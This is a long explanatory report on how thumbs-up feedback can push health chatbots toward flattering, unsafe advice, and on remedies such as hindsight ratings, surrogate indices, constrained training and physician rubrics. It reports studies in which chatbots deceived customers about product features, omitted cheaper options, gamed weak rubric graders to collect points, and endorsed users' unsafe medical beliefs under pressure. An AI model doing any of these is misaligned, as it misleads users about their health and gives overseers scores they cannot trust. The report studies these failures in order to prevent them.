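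new dosage = 0.95 × old dosage + 1 if the app has sent any suggestion since the last decision point, or + 0 if it hasn't

With five decision points a day, someone who gets a suggestion every time approaches a dosage of 20. If the app then sends nothing, the dosage falls by about 23% in a day and 83% in a week. The algorithm uses the dosage to estimate how much a suggestion now would reduce future walking, and favours sending one only if the expected gain is larger than that loss. In the worked example, a loss of 0.15 in log steps would reduce the probability of a suggestion from 80% to 58% at home and from 53% to 21% at work.

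This method still measures burden by its effect on walking. A person can dislike the messages without walking any less, at least until they delete the app. *Adaptive Interventions with User-Defined Goals for Health Behavior Change* (2023) instead includes a separate penalty for burden. In its simulation, an app that always sent notifications produced more steps than one that sent them only when the user was below their goal, but had a lower overall reward. The researchers chose the penalty, so the simulation illustrates the trade-off but doesn't measure how much real people mind the notifications.

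People who leave also drop out of the data. Among users who stay, an app that nags people into 300 extra steps a day but loses 40% of them within three months would look better than a gentler one that adds 220 steps and loses 10%. But if people who leave go back to their old habits, the average gain across everyone who started would be 180 steps with the nagging app and 198 with the gentler one. The published trials are open to a mild version of this error. Arévalo Avalos and colleagues excluded 54 people who had texted "STOP", and DIAMANTE excluded people with too few days of data.

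A thumbs-down takes one tap and can reveal irritation before the user stops walking or abandons the app. Sensors also miss much of what makes a message unwelcome, such as a meeting, a sore knee or the third reminder that day. Next to the thumbs, HeartSteps put a button that turned off suggestions for up to 12 hours, and pressing it is an even clearer sign of irritation.

*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* cautions that a missing response can mean disengagement and shouldn't count as neutral. In the Smoker-to-Smoker trial, most people who never rated a message didn't answer the final survey either. An app could therefore use behaviour to judge which advice works, and treat a run of thumbs-downs or a sudden lack of responses as a reason to send fewer messages or change their timing. These trials didn't test whether that would keep people from leaving, but the HeartSteps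 ratings could at least show whether people who gave more thumbs-downs were more likely to quit early.

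## Would asking users later, or asking a different question, correct the signal?

In an experiment with shopping advice, a chatbot trained on ratings that took account of how a purchase turned out served people much better than one trained on immediate ratings. This method is harder to apply to health advice, because a stroke may come years after any survey. Better questions, goals that users set in advance and statistical corrections can each remove some errors, but can also fail in ways that don't show up in the ratings.

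### Ratings with hindsight

*Delayed feedback* is a judgement a user gives after the consequences of advice start to show. Six weeks after the firm reply about blood-pressure tablets, the user has made the awkward phone call and got over the bad news. Present bias and dislike of bad news should therefore affect the rating less than on the day of the reply.

Waiting for real consequences is slow, and some users would be harmed by them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulated the consequences instead. Someone who rates advice right away has to guess how it will turn out, so a chatbot can earn a better rating either by giving better advice or by making the guess more optimistic. In *hindsight simulation*, a language model simulates what the user would do and what would happen next, and the rater sees this before judging. Exaggeration then no longer improves the rating, as long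 as the chatbot's claims don't influence the simulated outcome.

Their main setting was a shop with three products, such as televisions, whose features only the chatbot could see. A simulated customer with one essential requirement, such as 8K resolution, questioned the chatbot and then bought a product or left. The researchers scored the benefit to the customer as −1 for a product that lacked the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a product that had it, less if the customer overpaid. After training on immediate ratings, a small chatbot claimed features that products didn't have, and the average benefit was −0.71. The average benefit was +0.18 after training on hindsight ratings, and it was still positive (+0.12) when the chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes, so the simulation didn't have to be very accurate.

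Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, who each considered one hypothetical purchase. Participants rated the chatbot, and those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
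|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a developer who looked only at those would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

Hindsight didn't remove every incentive to mislead. Liang and colleagues describe a customer who wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on hindsight ratings named a $950 model as the only one that qualified, although it had information showing that a $770 model did too. The customer got adjustable racks and had no reason to complain, because the hindsight covered only the product they had bought. Hindsight ratings could miss a similar omission by a health assistant. A user whose tablets cause dizziness may be satisfied with advice to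 put up with it, and never learn that the prescriber could have offered a different drug.

Shopping also suits the method unusually well, because a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how much a rater can miss by seeing only the first N periods after the advice. The error in comparing two chatbots is at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the best and worst that a single period can be for the user, and γ is the discount applied for each period of waiting. Suppose a period is a week and γ is 0.99, which makes next year count for about 59% as much as today. A six-week survey could then miss up to 93% of everything at stake, and a two-year survey could still miss 35%.

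The raters in training compared two shops instead of giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A developer could ask users to rate each reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down later and train on those ratings with KTO, but the experiment didn't test that.

### How later approval can mislead

Most people who follow bad advice are lucky enough to avoid harm. Suppose 2% of users who stay off their tablets have a stroke within two years, compared with 1% of those who restart them. Of every 100 users who believed the reassuring reply and stayed off the tablets, 98 will have had no stroke and can truthfully report that the advice worked out well.

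A thumbs-down also doesn't record how bad an outcome was. Even if every user followed the reply they got and everyone who had a stroke changed their rating to a thumbs-down, approval after two years would fall only from the earlier 45% to about 44.6% for the firm reply, and from 85% to about 83.3% for the reassuring one. The strokes hardly affect the comparison because a stroke and an irritating sentence each count as one thumbs-down. Simulated hindsight has the same problem if the rater sees one possible future per conversation. A developer could show the rater the risk across thousands of simulated futures, but this would require a good medical estimate of that risk, which the developer could use to judge the advice directly.

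People can rationalise a choice after making it. Someone who has been off their tablets for six weeks has more reason to defend that decision than they did after three. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a chatbot's endorsement made people more certain they had been right, so the reassuring reply might strengthen this tendency.

Asking users later is less likely to correct the signal when the assistant has shaped what they believe. *Who's in Charge?* analyzed Claude conversations for signs that the chatbot had led users to adopt false beliefs or act against their own values. Conversations in which users had acted against their values, and often said they regretted it, had a thumbs-up rate well below the baseline. Where users had adopted false beliefs, the rate was above the baseline, and most of those users went on believing them. These ratings were of whole conversations that already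 contained the signs, not answers to a later survey, but they suggest that users' feedback reflects regret only when they notice that something went wrong.

A user who learned from an assistant that feeling fine means having normal blood pressure will apply the same test six weeks later and approve of the advice because they feel fine. Liang and colleagues' method avoids this by getting the outcome from a source separate from the chatbot. A real app could imitate it by asking users to measure their blood pressure before they rate old advice. A reading of 180 over 100 might change the 55-year-old man's opinion of the reassuring reply. A reading would be less decisive for the 84-year-old woman, who has to weigh it against her dizziness.

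Clinicians avoid what Tahseen calls collusion by testing a patient's account, which they can do without disbelieving it. A second survey only gives the developer another account from the same person, but the developer can test that account against a blood pressure reading or a pharmacy record.

### Three different questions

A user can give different answers to "Did you like this reply?", "Was it accurate?" and "Are you glad you were told?" The man of 55 might dislike the firm reply but believe it was accurate, and he might be glad he got it once he has seen a high reading.

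Asking users about accuracy is useful when they have the facts. They know whether their doctor told them to stop taking a drug, whether the clinic had any appointments and whether the assistant got the drug's name right, but they usually don't know how much stopping it raises the risk of a stroke. A developer could ask users "Did this fit your situation?" and have clinicians judge the medical content.

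Asking users "Are you glad you were told?" measures *retrospective endorsement*, their later view of whether the advice was worth having. Users can say a message was valuable even if they disliked reading it. The question also allows for users who understood the warning and still decided to stay off the tablets, since they can be glad of the information without having followed the advice.

This question doesn't work well for users who got the reassuring reply, because they would be judging a pleasant message without knowing that it left out the risk. To compare the replies fairly, the survey has to supply the missing fact and then ask about it: "High blood pressure usually causes no symptoms but raises the risk of a stroke. Would you have wanted the assistant to tell you this?" The developer has a duty to give these users that information even without a survey.

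Evidence is mixed on whether people answer such questions differently. Enjoyment and learning diverged in Hall and Hart's study, but smokers gave nearly the same answers to the four questions Sadasivam and colleagues asked them. The smokers were rating short, vetted messages, and probably few of them were unwelcome in the way the firm reply is. A developer would have to try the questions on replies where honesty and comfort conflict. If the three answers still match nearly every time, the extra questions add little.

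### Goals set in advance

An app can also ask users what they want before a message annoys them. Suppose a man signs up with the goal "Help me keep taking my tablets unless my doctor tells me to stop." The developer can then compare his later reactions with that goal. If he gives a reminder a thumbs-down but keeps the goal, the developer can treat the reaction as a complaint about the wording or timing and keep the advice itself unchanged.

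*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for chatbots that give personal advice. Companies would offer at least one optional mode that aims at users' long-term well-being. Users would choose whether the chatbot acts as a "concierge" that carries out requests, a "collaborator" that thinks with them or a "coach" that challenges them. When the chatbot disagreed with a user, it would briefly explain why, citing the user's stated goals or evidence, and the user could overrule it, change the goal or switch modes. Days or weeks later, users would answer follow-up questions about things like regret and progress. Their answers would be used first to evaluate the chatbot and later, if they proved valid, to train it.

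Anderson and colleagues argue for this design but don't test it. To address the objections that follow-ups are noisy and threaten privacy, they make them optional and collect as little data as possible. That protects privacy but makes non-response a bigger problem, since people who volunteer may differ from those who don't. They also accept that choice doesn't remove all paternalism, because defaults and labels can steer people. For example, an app could tick "keep taking my tablets" for everyone and then cite the developer's preference as the user's own goal.

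Users' goals change, so a developer needs a rule for when a new goal replaces the old one. An explicit request should change the goal, but a thumbs-down shouldn't, since it may only reflect a bad mood. If the 84-year-old woman writes that she no longer wants reminders, the assistant can state the risk once, suggest she discuss the dizziness with her prescriber, and stop. It might ask again a week later, when she isn't annoyed by a recent reminder, and treat the same answer as final. The assistant is meant to serve her purposes, and holding her to the goal she set in January would overrule her.

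A change of goal deserves more caution if it rests on something false the assistant told her. If she dropped the goal because the assistant wrongly said her tablets no longer mattered at her age, the assistant should correct the error and let her choose again. Training could also corrupt the goals, because a model rewarded for progress towards users' goals might learn to suggest easy ones, such as "learn more about blood pressure".

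### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

Instead of waiting years to count strokes, a developer could predict them from what happens in the first few weeks. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out a standard method. A *surrogate* is an early measurement that stands in for a later outcome, as tumour size stands in for survival in cancer trials. Their index combines several surrogates into one prediction:

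index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

Y is the late outcome, S is the set of early measurements, X is what the developer knew about the person beforehand, and E means the average. The developer first estimates the index from records of earlier people whose late outcomes are known. They then run a new experiment, measure S, and compare the average index between the experiment's groups.

Suppose the only early measurement is whether a user is back on the tablets after six weeks. In past records, 2% of people who were back on them had a stroke within five years, compared with 4% of those who weren't. In a new experiment, 60% of users who get the firm reply are back on the tablets, and 35% of those who get the reassuring one. The index predicts strokes for 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 4% = 2.8% of the first group and 3.3% of the second, so the firm reply should prevent one stroke for every 200 users.

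This is correct only under three assumptions. The first is that the two groups in the experiment differ systematically only in which reply they got, which random assignment ensures. The second, *comparability*, is that the early measurements predict the late outcome in the same way in the old records and the new experiment. The third and crucial assumption, *surrogacy*, is that advice affects strokes only through the early measurements, so among people with the same S and X, which reply they got makes no difference to Y.

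The surrogacy assumption fails if advice affects health in a way that those measurements miss. For example, an exaggerated version of the firm reply might also get 60% of users back on their tablets, but frighten some so much that they avoid check-ups for years. If this adds one percentage point to the group's risk of a stroke, the true risk is 3.8%, worse than the 3.3% for the reassuring reply. The index would still be 2.8%, so the exaggerated reply would rank above the reassuring one. Adding check-up attendance to S would help, but only if the developer thinks of it and the avoidance starts within six weeks.

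Athey and colleagues point out that the data can't reveal the problem when one dataset lacks the late outcomes and the other lacks the treatment. A developer can test surrogacy only with complete data, including the late outcome, for some people. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that a hidden common cause can also bias the index, even when no path is missing. For example, careful people may be more likely both to take their tablets and to avoid smoking. The 2% and 4% in the old records would then exaggerate the tablets' effect, and the predicted benefit of the firm reply would be too large.

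The method has worked well in some tests. Athey and colleagues used six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments to predict the effects of a Californian job-training programme over nine years, and their predictions were close to the real results. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), estimates from a surrogate index matched the effects on 18-month revenue after the first month. Choosing whom to target by short-term revenue alone did not detectably improve on the existing practice. Combining early measures by how well they predict the late outcome can therefore work better than maximising one of them.

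*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared conclusions drawn from 14 days of data with those from 63 days in 200 tests at Netflix. The statistical conclusions matched about 95% of the time, but the early data identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that turned out to be worth launching. Netflix was also using an early version of the same measure it cared about later, which developers of a health assistant couldn't do for strokes.

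In *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), experts from 15 online platforms and four universities largely agreed that short-run and long-run effects rarely point in opposite directions. Changes to content quality are one exception. When Facebook stopped using some quality rules to rank posts for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. Replacing a warning with reassurance is also a change in quality, so a health developer can't rely much on the general pattern. The experts concluded that nothing can replace a well-run long experiment, even if a company can run only a few.

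Training on an index is riskier than using it to evaluate a finished model. Athey and colleagues note that clicks on advertisements may predict purchases when the advertisements are informative but not when they are clickbait. Thumbs-up could similarly predict good health in records from an honest assistant, because people approve of advice that helps them. A model trained to raise the prediction could then learn to earn thumbs-up by flattery, and thumbs-up would no longer predict good health.

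In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict 39 things that users of Ash, a mental health chatbot, might do after a reply, such as gaining an insight, complaining, or coming back days later. The researchers work at or with the company that makes Ash. They chose returning to the app as their long-term outcome because too few users complete repeated depression questionnaires.

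In simulated conversations, picking the replies most likely to make users agree with the chatbot achieved 95% of the gain in predicted user returns that the researchers' best combination of 26 signals did. But users wrote shorter messages and showed fewer signs of distress, which the researchers interpret as people disclosing less, not feeling better. Picking replies for signs of therapeutic progress instead gave users more insight and more negative feelings but hardly changed predicted returns, so a developer who measured only returns would choose the replies that increase agreement.

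Zhu and colleagues therefore used the combination, balancing these signals against each other. In a live test, the resulting chatbot kept more users and increased the signs of therapeutic progress, but the test didn't establish whether users' depression improved. Measuring later doesn't help if the measure is still a poor guide to welfare.

Kongsilp suggests learning from later actions, such as returning a purchase or cancelling a booking, which people don't do out of politeness. It is still unclear whether this works over long periods. Actions carry the same risks as the behavioural measures in the walking and pill-taking trials, and a prevented stroke leaves no action to learn from.

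### Correcting for who answers

Non-response bias affects late surveys even more than immediate thumbs, because people have had weeks to delete the app. *Inverse-probability weighting* corrects for it by giving extra weight to the kinds of people who seldom answer:

weight = 1 / probability that a person like this answers

Suppose 100 users got the firm reply. Of the 50 who still use the app, 45 endorse the advice. Of the 50 who stopped using it, 25 do, so the true endorsement rate is 70%. If 60% of current users and 20% of former users answer the survey, the developer hears from 30 current users, 27 of whom endorse the advice, and 10 former users, 5 of whom do. The raw rate is 32 out of 40, or 80%. Weighting corrects this by dividing each group's endorsements by its response rate, which gives 45 (27/0.6) and 25 (5/0.2), or 70 of the 100 users.

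This works because, among people who use the app in the same way, those who endorse the advice are no more likely to answer than those who don't. Statisticians call such data *missing at random*. Athey and colleagues note that the surrogate index relies on closely related assumptions.

Asking users later fails to correct the signal when their opinions of the advice affect whether they answer. Suppose that after six weeks, 70 of 100 users who got the firm reply endorse it, and 50 of 100 who got the reassuring reply endorse that one. Users who endorse the advice they got answer the survey 60% of the time, and the others answer 20% of the time.

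| | Firm reply | Reassuring reply |
|---|---|---|
| Users who endorse it | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Endorsers who answer | 42 | 30 |
| Others who answer | 6 | 10 |
| Observed endorsement | 42 of 48 (87.5%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |

The firm reply still scores higher, but its lead shrinks from 20 percentage points to 12.5. If the developer knows only that 48% of the first group answered, every answer gets the same weight of 1/0.48 and the result stays at 87.5%. Weights of 1/0.6 and 1/0.2 would recover the 70%, but the developer can't calculate them without knowing the opinions of people who didn't answer.

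The two replies stay in the same order here because endorsers are three times as likely to answer as other users in both groups. This triples the odds of endorsement for each reply, so the higher one stays higher. But the firm reply may make people angrier. If users who reject it answer 60% of the time instead of 20%, its observed endorsement rate falls to 42 out of 60, or 70%. The reassuring reply stays at 75% and now appears better.

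A developer can get the missing information by following up with a random sample of the people who didn't answer, perhaps by phone or with an offer of payment. In the table, 52 users of the firm reply didn't answer, and 28 of them endorse it. A random quarter would contain about 13 people, 7 of whom endorse it. If all 13 respond and each counts four times, the estimate returns to (42 + 28) out of 100, or 70%.

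Following up with a small sample of the users who didn't answer is expensive, but it replaces a guess about why they are silent with evidence. It works only if nearly everyone in the sample responds. Weighting answers to account for missing users also becomes unreliable when some groups almost never answer, because a respondent who had a 1% chance of answering counts as 100 people. Sigerson and colleagues warn that short experiments can miss inactive users entirely, and weighting can't make up for a group that gave no answers. In a health app, that group includes people who have died or are too ill after a stroke to reply, for whom the advice mattered most.

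## Which other rewards, limits and tests can keep the advice honest?

A developer can also leave users' reactions as they are and limit what the assistant learns from them. The most promising way is to exclude replies that don't meet medical standards, then use the reactions to choose among the rest. But a person or program has to grade the replies against those standards, and a model can learn to exploit a careless grader just as it can learn to please a user. Researchers have tried most of these safeguards on medical questions or simulated patients, but very few in products that patients use.

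### Limits before approval

In a weighted sum, a high enough approval score can make up for bad advice. A *constrained* problem instead sets a limit on harm and maximises approval within that limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a well-known version called Safe RLHF. The developer trains one model to score how helpful a reply is and another to score how harmful it is, and then trains the assistant to

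maximise E[r] − τ × KL, subject to E[c] ≤ h

In a health app, r could be a reply's predicted approval. Its predicted harm is c, and h is the highest average harm the developer will accept. E means the average over replies, and τ × KL is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Training algorithms need a single score, so Safe RLHF uses r − λ × c, as *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains. (This λ is unrelated to the weights in KTO.) The algorithm raises λ while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it once the cost is below. The assistant still trains on a weighted sum, but the developer chooses how much harm to tolerate and the algorithm finds the weight, whereas developers using an ordinary weighted sum choose the weight and find out about the harm later.

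Suppose the cost is 1 for a reply that hides the risk of stopping the tablets and 0 for any other. As before, the reassuring reply starts with a 30% share, approval is 0.85 for the reassuring reply and 0.45 for the firm one, and τ is 0.2. Without a limit, one round of training raises the share of reassuring replies to 76%. If the developer limits this share to 5%, λ has to rise to about 0.82, and training then cuts the share from 30% to 5%.

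A limit on the average still allows harm to fall on the same few people. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that even its stricter method enforces safety on average rather than for each reply. If a few users approved of every reassuring reply and never of a firm one, training with λ at about 0.82 would raise their share of reassuring replies from 30% to about half, while the average across all users stayed near 5%. A chatbot that harmed only the 2% of users who were gameable, as in Williams and colleagues' experiment, would also meet a 5% limit.

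A limit on every reply avoids this. Suppose a checker rejects any answer to the tablet question that leaves out the risk or doesn't tell the user to contact a professional. The reassuring reply then fails, however much people like it. The clear firm reply (60% approval) and the blunt one (45%) both pass, and the assistant learns from users' reactions to prefer the clear one.

The checker will make mistakes, and training can magnify them. Suppose it passes 5% of reassuring replies, all worded like "listening to your body is important". These would start as about 2% of the replies that pass. If users liked them as much as other reassurance, they would make up 14% after one round of training and 54% after two. Williams and colleagues' filters failed in a similar way. A developer should therefore have clinicians read a sample of the replies that pass, especially the best-liked ones.

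The limit also has to apply to the conversations that the reactions come from. Han and colleagues used separate prompts for each reward, with ordinary users' conversations for hearts and deliberately risky requests for safety. If someone in an ordinary conversation mentioned stopping their tablets, it seems only the heart score would have determined which reply counted as best.

PERSPeCT, the stop-smoking recommender, comes closest to testing this safeguard in a health product, because it used ratings only to choose among vetted messages that its rules allowed. No published test seems to exist for a health chatbot that writes its own replies.

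### Learning only about delivery

A stricter version lets reactions influence the tone, length and timing of a message but not its medical content. Similarly, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that users can change its models' tone implicitly but must give an explicit instruction to override a default such as truthfulness. A health assistant probably needs a firmer rule, because a user who writes "just tell me it's fine" has arguably given such an instruction.

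A developer could build this with two models and a checker. The first model lists the facts the user needs and the next step, and is never trained on user reactions. A second model, trained on those reactions, turns the list into a message, and the checker compares the message with the list. For the tablets, the list might say that high blood pressure usually has no symptoms, that stopping can raise the risk of a stroke, and that the user should call the prescriber or pharmacist now.

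The second model could still change the advice without deleting anything. It could put the warning after two paragraphs of congratulations, or add that the user may go ahead anyway. *MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) tested models on conversations in which users resist sound medical advice. Many unsafe replies mentioned a risk or recommended seeing a professional, but then told the user how to go ahead, such as what dose to take or what to watch for. A checker that only looked for a warning would pass these replies. A better one would predict what the user is likely to do after reading the message.

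Sycophancy can also spread through training data that looks harmless. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports an experiment that trained models to prefer one "teacher" model's replies to another's. The more sycophantic the preferred teacher was compared with the other, the more sycophantic the trained model became, even though none of the examples contained explicit sycophantic agreement. Filtering out suspicious examples didn't solve the problem unless the researchers removed a large part of the data.

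That experiment used comparisons between replies rather than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But a developer who collects such ratings on several versions of an assistant could have the same problem if the most flattering version gets the most approval. Training a new model on that version's liked replies about appointment times or recipes might then make the model more flattering when it gives advice about tablets.

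The walking and pill-taking apps learned from users' behaviour, but they could only send prewritten messages. There seems to be no trial of a health chatbot that uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to adjust the wording of its advice but not the content.

### Scoring rules written by doctors

Both of these safeguards need a medical standard, and doctors can supply one. OpenAI's HealthBench is a set of 5,000 health conversations, each with its own *rubric*, a list of criteria that physicians wrote for that case. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, explain how it works. Each criterion has positive points if it describes something a good reply contains, or negative points if it describes an error or a danger. A language model decides which criteria a reply meets, and the score is

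points for the criteria met / total of all positive points

The table applies an invented rubric to the tablet question.

| Criterion | Points | Firm reply | Reassuring reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to contact the prescriber or a pharmacist promptly | +10 | Met | Not met |
| Explains that high blood pressure usually has no symptoms | +7 | Met | Not met |
| Asks about age, symptoms or the latest reading | +5 | Not met | Not met |
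| Treats feeling fine as a sign that stopping is safe | −8 | Not met | Met |
| Score | | 17/22 (77%) | −8/22 (−36%) |

Developers can use such scores to test a finished model or as a reward in training. Either way, the score doesn't depend on whether the user liked the reply.

Model graders agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other. In Hisada and colleagues' study, pairs of physicians judging the same replies gave the same verdict on 75.6% of criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), three leading models used as graders scored 79 to 81 out of 100 for agreement with human experts in medicine and science, within the range for agreement between physicians on HealthBench. Smaller graders can be much worse. One matched the three leading models on only 62% of medical criteria, mostly because it gave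 credit too easily.

Model graders agree better with people when the question is simpler. In *SycoEval-EM*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had model graders and physicians judge whether a simulated doctor had given in to a patient's demand. They agreed almost perfectly across 95 conversations (a kappa of 0.957, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The model that rated coaching transcripts in Srinivas and colleagues' study had a vaguer task and did worse.

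A newer benchmark, *HealthBench Professional* (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026), tests a real health product, ChatGPT for Clinicians, using conversations that physicians had with it. At least three physicians worked on the rubrics for each conversation, and in about a third of the conversations the physician was deliberately trying to make the model fail. The product scored higher than physicians who had unlimited time and access to the web. *InclusionMed* (2026) notes that the score covers 525 cases and is adjusted for length, because longer replies can influence automated graders. But a clinician asking about a patient has less reason than the patient to hope for reassurance, and the benchmark measures the quality of replies rather than their effect on health.

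### How rubrics fail

Good advice in one country can be wrong in another. Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench cases for Japan, for instance by replacing American blood-pressure categories with Japanese ones. Switching from a plain translation to the adapted version changed the grader's verdict on 17.7% of the modified criteria, while simply grading the same replies again changed it on 7.3%. The overall ranking of 18 models stayed roughly the same, so a developer who looked only at total scores could have missed the errors.

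A model can also learn to collect points without giving better advice. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model on about 12,500 medical prompts, with rubric scores as the reward. When a weak grader did the scoring, the model learned to exploit the grader's mistakes. Three stronger graders unanimously rejected 39% of the model's newly gained points early in training and 65% by the end. The weak grader often gave full credit when a reply met only half of a criterion, or credited something the reply only implied. For example, it might count "keep an eye on your blood pressure" as advice to call the prescriber.

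With a strong grader, the share of rejected points stayed between 15% and 21%, but the replies still got worse in other ways. The three leading models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they compared replies using the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without them. On seven-point scales, the trained model's replies improved by 1.07 points for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual accuracy, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

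Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics' design was partly responsible. About 90% of the points were for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% were for being correct or avoiding something. Physicians' rubrics in HealthBench were less lopsided, at 76% and 22.5%. A model trained on the tablet rubric could likewise earn a perfect score by explaining everything about blood pressure and burying "call your pharmacist" deep in the answer. Adding criteria with negative points for false claims, irrelevant material and buried advice might help, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this. They also used language models, not doctors, to judge overall quality.

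The researchers found a warning sign that doesn't require stronger graders. They had the model write replies while seeing the rubric, then measured how likely it was to write the same replies without the rubric. With the weak grader, this likelihood stopped rising at about the time real quality did, while the training score kept climbing. A developer could stop training at that point.

A more basic limitation is that the doctors who write a rubric know only what is in the conversation. They can award points for asking whether a doctor told the user to stop, but they can't know the answer. If the 84-year-old woman gives a high-scoring reply a thumbs-down because it ignored her dizziness, the criteria may be at fault. Developers who use rubrics still need to read complaints and have clinicians revise the criteria when users point out an omission.

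### Training against sycophancy

Restricting what a model learns from reactions doesn't remove sycophancy it already has. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Zehr, 2026) tested three open models at each major stage of training and found that sycophancy was typically well established before any training on people's preferences. A developer who builds a health assistant on such a model may need to train against sycophancy directly.

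*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes recording a model's answer to a plain question, then training it to give the same answer when the user says they prefer a wrong one. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, instead divided the reward into five parts, including factual correctness, resistance to pressure and keeping a consistent position. This reduced sycophancy across five models on every measure they used. On a separate test in which users suggest an answer, sycophancy fell by up to 17 percentage points, although the training had not included that kind of pressure.

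Telling a model not to be sycophantic is less reliable than having it consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) found that the instruction brought moderate improvements and sometimes backfired. Considering the opposite suggestion brought sycophancy close to zero in the models tested, without making them ignore real evidence. In the tablet case, the assistant would consider whether it would give the same advice to someone who feared that stopping had been a mistake.

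Researchers have also tested methods for medical conversations. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) reports that extra training substantially reduced models' tendency to abandon a correct diagnosis under repeated pressure. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) describes software that adjusts a model's internal activity only when it detects a problem. A small model gave in to pressure in 570 of 600 tests without the software, but held out about as well as some models more than 25 times its size when the software was used. These tests used medical questions and cases, so they don't show how patients would respond to the changed models.

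### The risk of a stubborn assistant

A model can become less sycophantic by ignoring whatever users tell it, including things it needs to know. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how often models dropped a correct answer when a user merely objected, and how often they corrected a wrong answer when given evidence. They trained four small models to resist objections. In the worst cases, the training reduced valid corrections more than it reduced giving in. On one fact-checking dataset, a model gave in 33 percentage points less often but also corrected its mistakes about 50 points less often.

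Training on both skills together helped but didn't fully solve the problem. Depending on the model, the two skills still didn't improve together on one to three of the four datasets.

Even before this training, the models were less likely to correct themselves when the evidence came as the user's own claim instead of a reference note. One model's average correction rate was 54% with a reference note and 40% with a user's claim. Users of a health assistant nearly always supply facts in their own words. If someone objects to the firm reply with "My cardiologist told me to stop," a model that treats every objection as pressure would repeat the warning. The assistant should instead change its advice, perhaps by asking when that was and whether the cardiologist arranged a follow-up.

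It is less clear whether reducing sycophancy makes a model colder. Training for warmth made models less accurate in the earlier study, but training for accuracy won't necessarily make them less warm. Peng and colleagues told their simulated doctors to be empathetic and to follow guidelines, and two of the 19 models never gave in to a patient. But they didn't measure how well the models communicated, so those two may have been tactless.

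### What OpenAI changed after April 2025

After withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to the judgement of people who try a model by hand, and would sometimes let volunteers test a model before release. The first two changes address what went wrong in April, when OpenAI gave positive reactions more weight than testers' doubts. Volunteer testing may add little, because volunteers are probably unlike the average user.

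OpenAI's published principles now address users' longer-term interests too, with a 2026 commitment to optimise replies for "user benefit and not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". This rules out keeping people talking for its own sake, but it doesn't settle how to measure benefit or whether a thumbs-up is evidence of it. OpenAI also says the document containing these principles is partly a target, and that training can accidentally teach a model to behave differently.

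OpenAI has published tests of how well its models follow the document, and reports that its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. The tests use few examples to cover a very wide range of behaviour, so a health developer who builds on such a model can't assume that it will give honest advice about medication.

### Simulated users who resist good advice

A more specific test has a simulated user argue with the assistant. Joy and Farhan wrote 600 conversations in which a user holds an unsafe medical belief and defends it over five messages. A physician checked the safe advice for each conversation. The table shows how often 20 models supported the unsafe belief.

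| What the user does | Replies that support the unsafe belief |
|---|---|
| Asks the first question | 5.9% |
| Cites their own experience | 58.5% |
| Says that friends or family agree | 39.0% |
| Cites articles, videos or posts | 73.4% |
| Demands agreement | 75.7% |

The fall at the third message is only a small improvement, because 46.3% of replies there were too vague to count as safe or unsafe. A developer who tested only the first question would have found a mostly safe assistant. Instructing the assistant not to be sycophantic reduced unsafe replies across the five messages from 58% to 44%, which is still far too many for a health product.

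The models differed widely, with GPT-5.4-Mini supporting the unsafe belief in 21.9% of its replies and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 66.1%. Peng and colleagues found an even wider range when simulated patients demanded unnecessary scans, antibiotics or opioids over ten exchanges. All the models had the relevant guidelines in their instructions, but some never agreed to the demands and at least one always did. Newer models, larger models and those with higher scores on medical knowledge tests weren't consistently better, so a developer has to test the model it plans to use.

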